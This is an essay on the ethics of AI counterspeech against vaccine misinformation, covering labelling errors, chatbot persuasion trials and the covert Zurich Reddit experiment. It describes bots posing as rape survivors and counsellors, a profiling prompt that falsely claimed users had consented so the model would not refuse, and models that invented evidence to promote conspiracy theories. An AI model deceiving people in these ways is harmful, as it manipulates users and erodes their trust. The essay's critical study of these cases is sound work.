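Replacing human annotators entirely would lose some of their judgement. Zaghouani argues that annotators' disagreement about whether a statement is offensive is a fact about society that a single label hides. Munir and colleagues tested how much personal experience contributes to such judgements by having 104 people label ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender, 60 of them after talking to a chatbot about related experiences. Those 60 rated the posts as more harmful, averaging 3.12 on a five-point scale against 2.78 for the others, and agreed less with one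 another. The samples were small and the effects modest.

This argument is weaker for health claims. Whether a vaccine causes autism does not depend on the annotator's background, and disagreement about it is mostly error. But annotators also decide whether a post is a joke, whether a parent is asserting something or asking about it, and whether a reply is condescending, and experience helps with all of these. A model can at best predict how convincing people would find a reply, so a team that wants to know whether replies convince people still needs human raters.

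The experiment by Munir and colleagues also shows that drawing on annotators' experience can put them at risk. Their chatbot steered the conversation towards subjects such as race, disability, sexuality and class, and was instructed never to name them as topics. It then turned each person's answers into a first-person story. A version for health posts would presumably collect stories about illness and bereavement, and annotators would need to know beforehand which subjects the chatbot would steer them towards.

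Replacing annotators with a model also costs them income. The American data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity already had too few paid hours, and they might reasonably prefer reading unpleasant posts to losing the job. A team that saves money by using a model should not describe the decision purely as protection, at least not without asking the annotators.

Partly replacing annotators with a model can make the remaining work worse. Qian and colleagues observe that as software takes over routine annotation, people increasingly get the complex and sensitive items. If a model sorts the obvious vaccine posts and passes on the rest, annotators will see fewer posts, but a larger share will be ambiguous personal stories like the mother's in the support forum. Those take longer to judge and are more likely to upset annotators, so a team that works this way should lower the daily limit and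 raise the pay per post.

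## Deciding what is false, and persuading without manipulating

In a finished counterspeech system, the labels decide who gets a reply. If a label is wrong, the system tries to change the mind of someone who was right, joking or only asking a question. A patient who visits a doctor has asked for advice. A Reddit user who posts about vaccines usually hasn't, so whoever sends the reply needs a justification. A reasonable one has four conditions:

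1. The belief is false.
2. Correcting it does some good.
3. The reply engages the person's reasoning.
4. Other people cannot easily turn the tool to harm.

### How many labels are wrong

The people who labelled posts for Anik and colleagues agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 between pairs. The annotators then settled on a single label for each post through discussion, which makes labels consistent but can also let the most confident person decide.

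The classifier added 831 posts. Its F1 score of 0.76 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged posts that contain misinformation) and recall, so the score alone doesn't determine how many of the 831 are mislabeled. If precision were also 0.76, 24% of them, or about 200, would be mislabeled.

The appendix gives the actual precision for misinformation as 0.82, with a recall of 0.68, which brings the estimate down to about 150. But the test posts seem to have been split about evenly between the two classes, whereas only a third of the hand-labelled posts were misinformation, and precision falls when misinformation is rarer. The classifier caught 68% of the misinformation in the test and wrongly flagged 16% of the other posts. In 1,000 posts, 340 of them containing misinformation, it would therefore flag about 231 correctly and 106 wrongly, a precision of 68% or 69%.

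The classifier did better in the team's own check of 100 machine-labelled posts, matching the annotators' final labels 88.1% of the time. The team also reports a kappa of 0.73, and kappa would have been zero if the classifier had given every post in the sample the same label. The sample therefore probably included posts the classifier had cleared as well as posts it had flagged, so 88.1% is not quite the accuracy of the 831 labels.

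| Basis for the estimate | Flagged posts that are right | Wrong labels among the 831 |
|---|---|---|
| Human check, taken at face value | 88% | about 100 |
| Reported precision for misinformation | 82% | about 150 |
| F1 score used as if it were precision | 76% | about 200 |
| Test error rates, if a third of posts are misinformation | 68% | about 260 |

The program flagged only 831 items in total, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. About 21,000 posts and comments remained after the hand labelling, and a program that wrongly flags 16% of harmless items would have made more than 2,000 mistakes on them. The team may have run it on part of the collection, or kept only the posts it scored most confidently, in which case the true error rate could be lower than the test suggests.

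These errors harm the people who wrote the posts. Someone who asked whether a rumour was true may appear in a public dataset as a person who spread it. If the system were answering real people, they would also get a polite public correction of a claim they never made. Missing a false post does its writer no such harm, so a system that replies in public should accept lower recall for higher precision. Checking every flagged post by hand would also have been affordable. At three minutes each, one person could read all 831 in about 42 hours, which costs roughly $620 at the project's rate of $15 an hour.

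### Experiences and claims

The mother in the support forum wrote that her son had a seizure the night after his vaccination, that the vaccine gave him epilepsy, and that the clinic would not record it. She saw the seizure herself. Her statement about epilepsy is a causal claim, and large studies of children provide evidence about it, although they cannot completely settle what happened to one child. An annotator in Texas had no way to check what the clinic did. A single misinformation label covers all three statements, and a reply based on that label may seem to deny the seizure.

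The Texas rule on "unverified" claims makes this worse. Annotators can't verify a stranger's symptoms, so one who applied the rule literally could mark almost any story on r/vaccinelonghaulers as misinformation.

Stanley, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse*, studied regret, which avoided the need to judge whether posts were true. Their annotators labelled 2,000 YouTube comments for whether the writer expressed regret about a Covid-19 vaccination, and whether the story was the writer's own or somebody else's. One commenter complained that a clinic had postponed a mammogram because the vaccine can make lymph nodes swell, and that nobody had mentioned this beforehand. The comment is full of distrust but contains no obvious falsehood. When the team ran its classifier on a much larger collection, it detected regret in only 1.1% of the comments about vaccines,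 and in 2.9% of those on the channels of vaccine-sceptical influencers.

One Republican, one Democrat and one Independent labelled each comment, and the majority decided the label. This suits a question about regret, because people with different politics may read the same bitter remark differently. It is less suited to medical facts, since a majority vote cannot settle whether a vaccine causes autism. A mixed panel could still help a counterspeech team decide whether a post asserts something, jokes or asks a question. It might also reveal that people on one side tend to mark the other side's opinions as misinformation. But with only one person from each group per post, a dissenting vote may reflect the individual rather than their politics.

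In *RELIANCE* (Balloli, Chi and colleagues, 2026), clinicians labelled 409 statements from TikTok videos about pregnancy separately for accuracy and harm. About 30% of the statements were inaccurate, but only 16% were harmful. The paper's example of a harmless falsehood is the claim that eating vegetables makes a baby smarter, and its example of a harmful one is an advertisement for a "fertility cocktail". A counterspeech team that labelled harm separately from accuracy would have a reason to leave many false posts alone.

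Balloli and colleagues also found that language models were about 15% worse at detecting inaccuracies in a whole video than at checking a single claim. The Texas system works on whole posts. If it first picked out the claim to correct, it could address the cause of the boy's epilepsy without appearing to question whether the seizure happened.

### When official sources change

Under the Texas guidelines, a post is misinformation if it contradicts medical research, public-health guidelines, or bodies such as the WHO, the CDC and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Contradicting any one of these is enough, though this makes little difference as long as they all agree.

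In January 2026 the CDC changed its childhood vaccination schedule to resemble Denmark's shorter one. According to Techdirt, a technology news site strongly critical of the change, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. made it outside the normal scientific process. The American Academy of Pediatrics and others sued, and in March a federal court blocked the changes while the case continued, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). The administration appealed. In June President Trump signed an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and called on parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. The federal committee that advises on vaccines has also had too few members to make decisions, according to CIDRAP's *Welcome! Everything is fine…except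 there is still no ACIP quorum*.

Official positions on a vaccine claim can change without a new discovery about vaccines. Suppose someone wrote on r/DebateVaccines that healthy children do not need every vaccine on the American schedule. The claim contradicted the CDC in December 2025 and agreed with it a month later. After the injunction in March, the label would have depended on whether the annotator followed the agency or the court, and in June the president took the same position as the poster.

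Annotators should label factual claims as true or false, but treat disagreement with a recommendation as opinion. A vaccination schedule is a recommendation that weighs benefits against costs under local conditions. A Danish official cited by Techdirt pointed out that Denmark has free healthcare for everyone and fewer serious outcomes from the diseases it does not vaccinate against. "The measles vaccine causes autism" is a factual claim, and changing a vaccination schedule does not change the evidence against it.

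Annotators without medical training need some authority for the facts because they cannot assess the studies themselves. They could look for agreement among bodies that do not answer to the same government, such as the WHO, health agencies in several countries and professional societies. Requiring all of them to agree would be a mistake, because one government could then block any correction by changing its own agency's guidance. It seems better to follow a large majority, leave out posts where there is no such majority, and record the date and guidance behind each label so that others can recheck it.

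Changing guidance also affects the replies. The Texas prompt names the CDC, WHO and NIH as trusted sources, and the live web search may return old and new guidance together. Anik and colleagues describe the summarising step as resolving conflicts between sources, but its prompt only instructs the model to condense the evidence and drop redundant or speculative material. The prompt includes no rule about which source to follow. The automatic accuracy grade compares each reply with the retrieved evidence, so a reply that repeats an error from a retrieved page would score well.

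### Whether a correction does any good

Many parents hesitate to vaccinate their children against the human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer and several other cancers. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions*, tested whether chatbots could persuade them. Their preprint covers 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. The journal version covers nearly 1,300 and reaches the same main conclusion, according to Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026).

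The team randomly divided the parents into four groups. One got no message and another read official health material for at least three minutes. The other two chatted for at least three minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, either in its usual style or in a short, conversational one. Parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child on a scale from 0 to 100, starting from an average of 28. The table gives each group's gain compared with parents who got no message:

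| | Straight away | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official written material | about 12 points | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 10.3 | no clear gain | no clear gain |
| Chatbot, conversational style | 7.1 | no clear gain | no clear gain |

None of the groups reported more vaccinations than the parents who got no message. Factual mistakes probably do not explain the chatbots' weak results, because a clinician who checked 50 of their evidence-based messages found all of them accurate. But the comparison may overstate how well the written material would work in practice, since the experiment required people to spend three minutes on it. Sehgal told Penn Engineering that hesitant parents might not do that on their own.

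A larger American trial also found little difference between a chatbot and a leaflet. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports results from 7,368 people recruited in October 2025. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine raised intentions to vaccinate by 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 for daughters. A CDC leaflet raised them by 8.0 and 5.5, and neither difference from the chatbot was statistically significant. The chatbot was more likely to produce jumps of over 30 points, so it may help a minority of parents a great deal. Another model with web search checked the chatbot's 15,559 factual claims and rated 0.4% of them, about 60, medically inaccurate.

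The best evidence for an effect on behaviour comes from China. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,294 parents of girls in middle school access to a chatbot for two weeks, while 1,377 others received only the usual local promotion. In the chatbot group, 7.1% had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, against 1.8% in the other group. Most of these were bookings, and only 17 girls in the chatbot group had been vaccinated. Because the other parents received no additional information, the trial cannot show whether the chatbot worked better than other new information would have.

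The Chinese parents also asked the questions themselves, typically about a dozen each, and 89% of those who used the chatbot asked about safety. That is very different from receiving an uninvited Reddit comment of under 120 words. The nearest test is an experiment in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), in which Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. A conversation with a model then lowered their belief by 14.6 points out of 100, compared with 11.8 for a single tailored message and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated subject. One message can therefore have most of the effect of a conversation. But these people had agreed to take part and had first written out their reasons, and few people who post on Reddit do either for a bot.

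None of these trials measured the effect on people who only read an exchange, though they may be the larger audience on a public forum. For the person who posted, the results suggest that a generated reply would work about as well as a good leaflet, and it would reach people who would never open one. That benefit is real but modest when weighed against the risks of labelling and answering people who never asked.

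### Persuasion, nudging and manipulation

The benefits would not justify every way of changing someone's mind. Three kinds of influence need separating:

- Persuasion gives people reasons and evidence that they can weigh and reject.
- Nudging changes how a choice is presented so that people are more likely to pick one option, while leaving the others open and about as easy to choose.
- Manipulation works by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in a person's reasoning instead of engaging it.

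A useful test for manipulation is whether the influence would still work if the recipient knew exactly how it was meant to work. A link to a nearby clinic passes because it openly makes an appointment easier to get, while an invented warning that only three appointments remain fails because it works only on people who believe it. The test is imperfect because repeating a claim can make it seem truer even after a general warning about this "illusory truth effect". Passing the test therefore suggests that a method is acceptable but doesn't prove it.

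Factual argument does well on this test. The first of the two experiments in *Just the Facts* changed one ingredient of the conversation at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points. The reduction was 9.1 points when people were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and 11.6 when the model was instructed to inform people instead of persuading them. Neither result differed reliably from the standard version, although the experiment could not detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points. The reduction fell to 3.8 points when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

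Older research on vaccines also suggests that the information matters more than how it is presented. The review *Tailoring educational interventions targeting parental vaccine hesitancy* describes a trial with pregnant mothers in which a vaccine-information website improved hesitant parents' attitudes compared with usual care, whether or not the site included interactive social-media features.

Personalising a reply to address the reason a person has given is ordinary persuasion. If the mother writes about a seizure, a reply about seizures is more useful to her than a general leaflet. Adjusting the vocabulary to the reader, as Song and colleagues' system does, also helps people reason, provided the system guesses their reading level correctly and does not talk down to them.

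Problems start when a system chooses its argument based on what it has inferred about the person. It could read the mother's other posts, conclude that she is lonely and devout, and write as a fellow churchgoer. Her faith has no bearing on whether the vaccine caused epilepsy, so this would exploit her trust instead of addressing her question. One research team has already used personal details inferred from posting histories in covert replies to Reddit users.

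The Texas prompt instructs the model to begin with "an empathetic tone to validate user concerns". A model can truthfully write "A seizure is frightening for any parent", and leaving that out would be rude, but it would be lying about itself if it wrote "As a mum, I know how you feel". Even the truthful sentence can mislead readers who don't know that a machine wrote it, because sympathy from a stranger suggests that somebody cared enough to write.

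Chatbots also don't seem to need to feign feelings to persuade people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand linked larger changes in belief to factual argument, not to rapport, stories or appeals to empathy. Parents in the HPV trial found the usual-style chatbot more empathetic than the written material but rated it less effective. But in the same trial, chatbots that affirmed parents more had better results, while those that leaned more on evidence had worse ones. Sehgal and colleagues warn that this may only reflect which parents were already inclined to vaccinate. A resistant parent probably prompts a chatbot to give more evidence.

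**Emotional forecasts.** In October 2026 a behavioural-economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT how to convince a sceptical relative to vaccinate a child against measles. One of ChatGPT's suggestions was a "regret test", in which the relative imagines vaccinating the child, who gets a sore arm, and then not vaccinating the child, who catches measles and becomes seriously ill (Ross, 2026, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*).

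This appeal asks the parent to reason about consequences, so it is hard to call it outright manipulation. But it sets a common mild outcome against a rare terrible one, and an opponent of vaccines could reverse it by asking the parent to imagine a vaccine injury. Stating how likely each outcome is makes the comparison fair. ChatGPT's version did describe the serious outcome as less likely, and the comparison is not far-fetched during an outbreak.

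**Selective true facts.** Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. Suppose a reply correctly tells the mother that research does not support a link between the vaccine and epilepsy, but leaves out that the vaccine can occasionally cause a fever that triggers a seizure. She would conclude that the vaccine could not have contributed to what happened that night. If she later learned about fever seizures from a vaccine opponent, she would have good reason to distrust the next official reply.

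A reply limited to 120 words has to leave some facts out. A sensible rule is to include the true fact that most helps the other side, since a persuader is most tempted to omit it. The Texas evaluation would probably miss such an omission, because its accuracy grade compares what a reply contains with the evidence. Anik and colleagues say that their replies are not misleading, but their scoring does not test what false conclusions a reader would draw.

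### Turning the same tool round

A system that can argue people out of a false belief may be equally able to argue them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that had instructions to argue either for it or against it. The numbers are changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100:

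| Model | People | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them, and the standard safeguards made little difference. Participants rated its arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory. But debunking more often produced very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

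A simple instruction to be accurate cut the harmful effect by about two thirds and left the helpful one almost intact. In about 15% of conversations the model did not argue for the theory at all, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing true facts. The model still raised belief a little overall, because carefully chosen true facts can mislead. Costello and colleagues therefore distinguish the truth of each statement from the truth of the conclusion the statements support.

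The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, compared four newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the opposite, and belief fell by 14 points. Under those instructions, 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude and over 80% for the other two. A company can evidently build a model that resists this use, but three of the four tested did not.

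The participants were unsure about their theories, so the results may not apply to committed vaccine opponents or to people who already trust vaccines. The damage also seems reversible, since a corrective conversation straight afterwards in the first experiment brought belief to nearly 6 points below its starting level. However, people who meet a misleading bot on a forum don't get a corrective conversation.

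These results matter for counterspeech researchers because their systems are easy to adapt to spread misinformation. Anik and colleagues print all their prompts, and their model is free to download. Someone could replace the WHO documents with anti-vaccine websites and change a few words of the prompts. Replies would then get higher factual-accuracy grades for matching those websites. An instruction to be accurate would not prevent this, because the person misusing the system would delete it.

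Publishing a prompt gives propagandists very little help, because they can already get persuasive text from an ordinary chatbot. Software that finds people by their beliefs and posts to them automatically would help propagandists more. A team could publish its prompts and test results, which other researchers need, and withhold any software that selects accounts and sends replies.

### Paternalism

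One objection to counterspeech is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people's choices for their own good. On this view, adults are entitled to make up their own minds about their bodies, even if they decide badly. Many hesitant people have already heard the official case and rejected it, sometimes because a doctor or a government treated them poorly. A system that finds them by their opinions and sends them an argument treats those opinions as faults to correct.

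John Stuart Mill, a critic of paternalism, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good does not justify forcing them, but is a good reason to argue and plead with them. On that view, an unwanted reply is compatible with respect for autonomy, since the reader can ignore it. But Mill was thinking of one person arguing with another. A machine that answers every doubtful post in a forum, possibly on behalf of a government, can make the forum unusable for people who came to talk to each other, even if each reply is polite. The forum's members therefore need a way to stop it.

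Vaccination also affects people who have no say in it. The CDC guidance that ChatGPT cited to Ross recommends a first measles dose at 12 to 15 months, so most younger babies depend on the people around them not catching the disease. Pennsylvania had recorded more than 1,000 measles cases by early October 2026. The parent is also usually deciding for a child, who cannot weigh the argument and will live with the result. The appeal to autonomy is therefore weaker for a parent who refuses a measles vaccine than for an adult who declines a flu jab. It is strongest when nobody else is affected. The Texas keywords included "insomnia" and "diet", and a research team has little reason to intervene if somebody posts that a harmless tea cured their insomnia.

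Harm to infants can justify much more than a polite reply, including, in many countries, compulsory vaccination for school. But a rule that allowed even a little manipulation to protect infants would allow it on both sides, because the mother in the support forum also believes she is protecting children, and so do the people who would gladly write persuasive bots on her side. Requiring accuracy, by contrast, weakened the case for false theories far more than the case against them in the experiments by Costello and colleagues.

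## Testing persuasion on people who do not know they are in a study

Costello and colleagues tried to change the beliefs of people who had all agreed to take part in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tried to change the minds of Reddit users without their consent. They posted machine-written arguments on r/changemyview, a forum with about 3.8 million members, from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people.

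The accounts argued about dangerous dogs, housing and diversity programmes, not health. But a finished counterspeech system would work in much the same way, finding a post, writing an answer and publishing it underneath. A team that wants to know whether its vaccine replies work on real readers will be tempted to use the same design. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) discusses using language models against false beliefs, including vaccine hesitancy, and cites the experiment as a reason the field needs a shared ethical framework.

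The Zurich team's study was in one respect easier to justify than a vaccine project would be, because members of r/changemyview, unlike the mother in the support forum, invite others to argue against their opinions. They award a "delta" to replies that shift their view.

### How the experiment worked

The team described its method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, written while the experiment was still running. A program picked out new posts that a model could answer without knowing about anything after 2023, and assigned each one at random to one of three conditions:

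- In the generic condition, the models saw only the title and text of the post.
- In the personalised condition, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
- In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had earned deltas.

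The models wrote 16 drafts for each post. Another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and one of the team's accounts posted the winner, usually after around 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment to check that it was harmless.

According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the prompt for guessing personal traits falsely told the model that "the users participating in this study have provided informed consent" and told it not to worry about ethics or privacy. The team probably wanted to stop the model from refusing to profile strangers.

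The team started with 34 accounts. Reddit hid the posts of 21 within two weeks, and the other 13 stayed active (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). According to the study's abstract, no user ever said they suspected a machine was writing.

Many comments included invented personal histories. One account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third described poor care in a foreign hospital. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after the moderators released them. The account claimed an identity in 43% of them, and 65% appealed to direct personal experience, which a language model doesn't have. Such stories are influential on vaccine forums, where people often trust someone who has been through the same thing more than a health agency.

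### What the numbers are worth

The abstract covers 1,061 posts. The team dropped the 583 that later disappeared from the forum, leaving 478. The middle column below gives the share of comments on those 478 posts that earned a delta. The last column gives the lowest the models' figures could be, assuming none of the missing posts would have produced a delta and each condition lost the same proportion.

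| Who wrote the comments | Reported | Lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Models, personalised | 18% | 8% |
| Models, generic | 17% | 8% |
| Models, community-aligned | 9% | 4% |
| Human users | 3% | 3% |

Someone who has just awarded a delta presumably found the thread worthwhile and has less reason to delete it, so the reported figures probably overstate how persuasive the models were. The total for the whole experiment also suggests this. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives it as 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, about half the average of the three reported rates.

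How much this matters depends on whether the human baseline also excludes deleted posts, which the abstract does not specify. If it does, the same bias raises both results and the models' lead stands. If it doesn't, the personalised replies may have been three times as persuasive as people's, rather than six.

The comparison has other problems. The human figure averages over everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote only a couple of sentences, while each model comment had been chosen over 15 others. The team accounted for the models' quick responses, and it counted a delta for a human comment if the author awarded one anywhere in the following exchange. It also compared the models with experienced users who had already earned at least 30 deltas, and placed the personalised replies in the 98th percentile of that group. The models were probably better than most people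 at earning deltas, but the data can't show by how much.

Replies personalised by profiling people succeeded only about one percentage point more often than generic replies. The 95% confidence intervals were 13% to 25% for personalised replies and 12% to 23% for generic ones, so the difference could easily be chance. If the study's three groups were about equal in size, the team guessed the ethnicity and politics of some 350 people for that gain. This result gives health teams little reason to mine people's posting histories.

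A delta is also a weak measure of whether someone has been corrected. The forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the post, so the accounts argued against whatever the author believed, true or false. They claimed, for example, that the "controlled demolition" theory of the 9/11 attacks has some merit, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). If someone had posted that vaccines are safe, the rule would have required the accounts to challenge that.

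### The aftermath

The researchers submitted the plan to a Zurich ethics committee in April 2024 as one of four studies. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging". The university told 404 Media that the committee had advised the researchers to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee's recommendations are not binding. The researchers broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments and told participants nothing while collecting data, yet the paper's abstract states that the committee had approved the study.

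The university later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had started the experiment only after leaving in September 2024, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*).

On 17 March 2025 the team wrote to the forum's moderators, admitted breaking their rules and apologised, but argued that the subject was too important to leave unstudied. The moderators complained to the university. In their public account in *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) also accuse the team of switching from the "values based arguments" that the committee had considered to personalised ones without consulting it again.

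The committee gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. But the university called the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project "yields important insights". The moderators told the forum's members about the study on 26 April, 40 days after learning of it themselves.

Reddit then banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. The researchers decided not to publish. They had at first refused to apologise as the moderators wanted, but later issued a full apology. One of them told Giovanni Spitale, a Zurich scholar who opposes such experiments, that the team was receiving dozens of death threats. The canton's data-protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the profiling worried her, but she had not opened a formal investigation. In their 2026 summary of the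 affair, Jaidka and Ahmed list the banned accounts, the withdrawn draft and the warning, but no further penalty.

Giving up publication changed little in practice, because the draft had already spread and news outlets had reported its main figures. The moderators had wanted to deny the team any reward so that others would not copy it, but the team still got wide attention for results that had not been peer reviewed.

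### The researchers' defence

The team argued mainly that the test had to be realistic. Earlier studies paid people who knew they were in an experiment, but a user who meets a propagandist's bot gets no such warning, so the team thought "an unaware setting was necessary". The moderators answered that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models are, without involving anyone who had not consented. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that laboratory experiments had already found AI to be more persuasive than most humans.

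Defenders of the experiment can fairly reply that offline tests, in which people rate arguments, don't show whether people change their own minds about something they cared enough about to post. But realism depends mostly on participants not knowing which messages come from a machine, and much less on their not knowing they are in a study. A team could recruit members who agree that models may write some of the replies they get over the next month, without telling them which ones. These members might be more suspicious than usual, which would make the test less realistic, though the loss would be much smaller than the researchers implied.

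The realism argument is even weaker for health replies. The Zurich team wanted to know what a malicious actor could do, and such an actor would hide that its accounts were automated. A counterspeech team is testing its own tool, and if a health service would tell people that its replies are automated, an experiment with accounts that hide this measures the effect of something the service would never run.

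The team also appealed to the importance of the subject. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, accepted in comments to Ho that high social value can justify deception in research, but said that researchers should engage with the community when they plan a study. The moderators thought the experiment showed nothing new. Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, doubts that it had much scientific value. That is too harsh, since nobody had run a large field test before. But an important question does not make every study of it valuable. This one lost over half its data and could not separate good corrections from bad ones, so its value does less to justify the wrong done to its participants. Reddit did tighten its checks that users are human, as Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports, though the scandal may have prompted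 this more than the data did.

The human checks are the least convincing part of the defence. The researchers wrote that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", but The Decoder found an account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The statutory-rape story passed the same check. The reviewers apparently looked for dangerous content and did not count an invented victim as harmful. A health team could easily repeat this mistake by having a doctor check the medical facts while letting through an invented claim such as "my daughter had the same reaction and she's fine now".

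A better argument for the experiment is that members of r/changemyview had asked for opposing views, but they had asked for them from other members, under a rule against undisclosed bots, and nobody had asked to be profiled. The university passed on the researchers' opinion that "the bot, while not fully in compliance with the terms, did little harm". Nobody measured the harm, though a member who read a sensible argument about pit bulls probably suffered none.

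Some of the harm fell on the forum as a whole. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sarah Gilbert, research director of a Cornell laboratory that studies online communities, asked whether members will still trust that they are talking to people. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) also describes harm to the marginalised groups that the accounts impersonated and to other researchers, who may lose access to data because companies use such scandals as a reason to restrict it.

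The Coalition also believes that companies are running many similar experiments with even less oversight. If so, the outrage at one small academic team looks selective. But universities ask people to trust their research partly on the claim that they treat participants better than a company would.

### When US rules allow research without consent

The federal rules on research with people in the United States let an ethics board waive informed consent if it finds that a study meets five conditions:

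1. It involves no more than minimal risk, meaning that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If it uses identifiable private information, they could not practicably do it with information that does not identify people.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
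5. Where appropriate, participants will get relevant information afterwards.

Deceiving participants goes further than leaving them uninformed, because it deliberately gives them a false belief. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's expected value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. Researchers may not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. The federal rules also set lighter requirements for brief, harmless studies of adults who agree beforehand that the researchers may mislead them.

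In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst uses a similar checklist. The risk must be low, no other method can be available, the knowledge must be worthwhile, and a debriefing must let people opt out. She thinks the Zurich experiment would probably have failed the risk condition once a machine posed as a trauma therapist, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. She admits that she might not have foreseen this as a committee member.

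### A covert vaccine study

Suppose a team takes a system like the one by Anik and colleagues and has it answer 600 posts that a classifier has flagged as vaccine misinformation. Some are on r/DebateVaccines and others on support forums. The replies come from accounts that have ordinary usernames and do not mention a study. For a month the team reads what the 600 people write, compares them with 600 who got no reply, and then posts an explanation in each forum.

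The study meets the minimal-risk condition on r/DebateVaccines, where people come to argue. On a support forum, a reply may expose a frightened parent to a public argument about her child. If 82% of the flagged posts contain misinformation, the precision that Anik and colleagues report, about 110 of the 600 people would be corrected for posts that contain none. Medical mistakes could do more harm. Someone who describes chest pain after a Covid-19 vaccination and gets a soothing reply about how rare heart inflammation is may put off seeing a doctor.

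The team has a practicable alternative to covert testing. It could find out whether its replies change minds by posting them under an account that names the project. It might expect weaker results or fear that moderators would refuse, but neither makes the honest version impracticable. If likely refusal counted as impracticability, it would be easiest to justify enrolling people without consent when they were most opposed to the study.

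The study meets the condition on identifiable information because nobody can reply to a post without knowing which account wrote it. The condition would rule out guessing the posters' religion or income, which the replies don't need.

The team would follow 1,200 people's health posts for a month without telling them, and argue with half of them under a false appearance. Many people who distrust vaccines already suspect that institutions manipulate them, and in this study they would be right. They may then believe their own doctor less. Wardle and colleagues warn that a bad experience with one persuasive chatbot could affect how people see the technology in general, and that opponents could attack science by pointing to experiments in changing people's beliefs.

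The Zurich team had hoped to debrief the whole forum through its moderators, but a forum post misses everyone who has stopped visiting, and that may well include the authors who deleted their posts. The vaccine team would have to message each author, say that a program wrote the reply, list any errors in it, and offer to delete the author's data. It should also add the same facts to each reply, since people who only read the thread won't get a message.

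A debriefing could undo the good that the replies did. A father who booked a vaccination after reading an accurate reply may dismiss the evidence in it when he learns that no person wrote it. The debriefing message should therefore state plainly which medical facts still hold and where he can check them. Wardle and colleagues point out that researchers developed debriefing for single fixed messages. They doubt that it is enough after a conversation that adapts to each person.

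The study fails the second and fourth conditions, and on the support forums it fails the first as well. A board can grant the waiver only if it finds that all five hold, so this board should refuse. A team could remove most of the objections by labelling the account, staying out of support forums, having a person check each reply and asking the moderators first.

### Asking the community

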